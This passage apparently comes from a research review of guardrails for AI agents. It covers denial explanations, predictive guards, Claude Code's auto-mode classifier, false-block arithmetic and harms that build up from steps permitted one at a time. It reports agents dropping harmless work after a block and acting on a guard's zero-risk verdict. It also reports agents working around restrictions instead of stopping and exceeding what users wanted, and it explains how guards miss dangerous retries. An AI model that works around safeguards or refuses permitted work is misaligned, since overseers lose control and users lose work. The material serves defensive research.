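In the customer-service tests, Sankar and colleagues compared a bare denial with one that included the broken rule and a hint, for example to ask the customer for confirmation. Five Qwen models, ranging from 0.8 to 27 billion parameters, each attempted 278 tasks under every condition.

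| | No guard | Bare denial | Rule and hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 72.7% | 68.9% | 70.9% |
| Forbidden actions carried out | At least 33 | 0 | 0 |
| Blocked calls | None | 983 | 719 |
| Denied actions that the agent later carried out properly | None | 34 of 620 | 48 of 526 |

This supports the ToolSafe result, but the effects are smaller. Agents with explanations repeated fewer blocked calls and more often met the missing requirement, for instance by getting the customer's confirmation. The two-point gain in completed tasks could be due to chance. Four of the five models completed more tasks with explanations, while the largest completed fewer. The explanations probably didn't cause its decline, because in 35 of the 43 tasks that it solved only with bare denials, it never received a denial when run with explanations.

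Software can sometimes work out the correction itself. Sankar and colleagues found 252 denials caused by a wrong value in the call, such as a refund to the wrong account. A search program found a permitted version of 88 of those calls, typically in two milliseconds. They ran the search after the agents had finished, so they couldn't measure whether it would have helped the agents.

*Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a contrary result. It tests a guard that predicts the consequences of each action, blocks the risky ones and returns the prediction to the agent. One experiment kept the guard's risk judgments but replaced its explanations with irrelevant text, such as a remark that the workspace contains several folders. The agent was no less safe without real explanations, but it got less done. With the model Qwen3.5-27B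 on office-style tasks, the safety score rose from 85.1 to 88.6 out of 100, and the completion score fell from 82.4 to 71.9.

When the guard's judgments were reversed, so that it blocked actions it had classified as safe and allowed those it had classified as risky, the safety score reached 90.1 but completion fell to 13.7. The agent probably broke few rules because it did so little. A ranking based on safety score alone would have put this guard first.

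In both studies, explanations helped agents finish their work, but the studies differ on whether explanations also make agents safer. This may be because the two systems enforce verdicts differently. In the study by Zhao and colleagues, the host withholds a blocked action however the agent interprets the explanation. Mou and colleagues acknowledge that their agents sometimes fail to take in the feedback, which limits the protection, so better feedback could make more difference to safety in their system.

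Agents can also react too strongly to a block. In *AgentGuard* (2026), reviewers found that a guard for coding agents prevented an abnormal action in 129 runs, and the agent still completed all its harmless work in 100 of those. But in 55 runs, the agent left out harmless work that it could have finished. In the file example, the agent would learn that the company has to keep its financial records, and then also keep the temporary files it could have deleted.

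### Automatic approval in Claude Code

Developers of commercial agents have started to return reasons too. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announces that, from August 2026, a classifier would approve or block the coding agent's actions by default for users on most individual and team plans, instead of the user being asked each time.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a "deny-and-continue" approach. When the system blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer way without working around the restriction. After three denials in a row or 20 in a session, the system hands over to a person, or ends the process if nobody is available.

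One of Anthropic's examples closely resembles the request to delete old files. A user asked the agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work on the same code), and the agent tried to delete branches from the shared server. The user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. The classifier should block this because the request was vague and the deletion permanent. The agent lacks permission, so it should ask which branches the user meant.

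The classifier is designed never to approve some actions, such as sending secrets outside the organisation. A user who wants to do that has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. According to Anthropic's configuration guide, fixed rules for denying an action or asking the user also apply before the classifier runs.

Anthropic's own test suggests that asking a person about every action is not safer than using the classifier. It had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks, and replaced one permission request per session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 13.6% of these commands, and the classifier blocked 89% of them. Testers refused about 17% early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more requests. They may have been less careful because they weren't working on their own projects, but the decline over a session is a good reason not to turn every unclear denial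 into another question.

### False blocks over many steps

Even a fairly accurate guard will often interrupt a long task. Suppose it wrongly blocks a fraction f of harmless actions, and its errors are independent. If k guards must all allow each of n harmless steps, the chance of at least one false block is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿᵏ.

If a guard wrongly blocks 2% of harmless steps, a task of 20 harmless steps has a 33% chance of at least one false block. If three such guards must all allow every step, as under the strictest-wins rule, the chance rises to 70%.

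Real errors are rarely independent. If the three guards always make the same mistakes, the chance that a task has a false block falls back to 33%. Errors can also depend on the task. Suppose 5% of tasks involve alarming but legitimate material, such as malware samples that a security team is studying, and the guard wrongly blocks 40% of the steps in these tasks and none in the others. The false-positive rate is still 2% overall, but only about 5% of tasks have a false block.

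Both cases average 0.4 false blocks per task, so the affected tasks have eight each. With a limit of three denials in a row, the system would halt more than half of those tasks. An operator who looks only at the overall rate of 2% would not notice that the agent is almost useless to the security team.

Anthropic's classifier starts with a quick check that wrongly blocks 8.5% of harmless actions. A slower check, which reasons before it answers, reviews only the actions that the quick check flagged and reduces the rate to 0.4%. If errors were independent, the chance of at least one false block in 20 harmless actions would fall from 83% to 8%. Over 200 actions it would still be 55%, so ending the run at every denial would cut many long tasks short. If the agent can continue after a denial, a false block usually means only that it has to try again.

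The slower check also lets more dangerous actions through. On 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, the share missed rose from 6.6% to 17%. Each further attempt at a dangerous action gives the guard another chance to miss it. If its errors were independent, at least one of three attempts would get through 43% of the time. Similar attempts will often get the same verdict, which lowers this figure, but the added risk is still a good reason to limit retries.

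### When acceptable steps add up to harm

A guard that checks each step separately can also approve every step of a run that ends badly. Suppose the file-deleting agent copies the old files to a backup drive, then deletes the originals, which seems safe because there is a backup. Later, it deletes the backup to free up space. This also seems safe because backups are only copies, but the company has now lost its files.

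A guard could catch this if it kept a record of what the agent had already done. *MobileGrail* keeps such a record and adds an action's effect to it only after the guard has allowed the action and something has confirmed that it worked. The confirmation matters here because a backup that failed halfway shouldn't count as a copy.

*Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) reports that in 22 of 60 runs with a live agent, actions that were each permitted added up to a breach of the user's consent. A guard that checked only whether each action fitted the user's request did not measurably reduce these breaches, but one that also considered how the actions combined eliminated them.

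Some violations don't appear even in the complete record of one run. In another example from Pandey and colleagues, a scheduling assistant is allowed to reveal when its user is free but not why the user is busy. Suppose the user is free on Tuesday and Thursday, and the assistant offers Tuesday when Wednesday's appointment is an ordinary meeting but Thursday when it is a confidential interview. Either offer is fine by itself, but comparing them shows that the choice depends on the private reason.

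A guard that sees only one run can't detect that private information influenced an offer without also blocking some harmless offers, because an assistant that ignored the information could have made the same offer. Pandey and colleagues showed such cases to nine language model judges. The judges approved almost every action when they saw one run at a time, but flagged the problem when they saw two runs together. None of the six existing guards the researchers surveyed compares runs. This limitation matters mainly for rules about what private information may influence, since most other rules concern a single run.

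More accurate verdicts on single steps don't solve the problem either. Zhao and colleagues had their guard try each action in a separate copy of the environment and base its verdict on what happened. The safety score was 84.7, about the same as when the guard predicted the outcome, and violations still occurred later in the runs. In one recorded case, an agent treated a prediction of zero risk as confirmation and went ahead without checking further. An "allow" can give an agent false confidence, especially if the guard checked for only one kind of harm.

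### Whether enforcement should rely on the agent's understanding

A sceptic could object that the attention to reasons is misplaced, because companies install guards in case agents misunderstand instructions or are controlled by an attacker. A denial that works only if the agent understands and accepts the reason offers little protection in either case.

The evidence supports this objection on enforcement. On office-style tasks, Zhao and colleagues compared predictions the agent could consult with checks it couldn't skip. Optional predictions changed the safety scores of four models by between −3.4 and +2.6 points, while compulsory checks raised all four scores by 2.7 to 10.1 points. But on simulated household tasks, compulsory checks increased the share of runs confirmed as both safe and successful for only one of the four models.

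Lian, Tsai and colleagues (2026) found in *From Denial to Detour* that agents treat an unexplained failure much like a technical fault. Agents stopped more often when they received a policy reason, but not reliably enough for the host to leave enforcement to them. In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026), Anthropic reported that its models had often worked around restrictions instead of stopping.

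The host therefore has to block a forbidden action regardless of what the agent concludes. Sankar and colleagues' guard does this, and their agents carried out no forbidden calls, with or without explanations. This guarantee holds only if the written rules are right and every consequential action passes through the guard. Claude Code's classifier also ignores the agent's own messages, so the agent can't use them to get an action approved.

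The explanation is still worth including. The host can enforce the denial and also send the reason, which reduced blocked calls by 27% in the customer-service tests. A code for one of the four meanings would tell the agent whether to stop, change its method, ask someone or try again, without revealing how the guard detects violations. The guard could also suggest a correction, but only when the method is forbidden and the goal is allowed.

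Even a clear explanation is of little use if the agent can't act on it. Sankar and colleagues also tested agents that had permission to read data but no way to get approval for changes. Although these agents received explanations, the share of ordinary tasks they completed fell from 53.1% to 12.5%. In the telecom tasks, which rarely required changes, the share stayed at about 75%. The agent with the old files would be in the same position if it learned that a manager had to approve the deletion but couldn't contact one.
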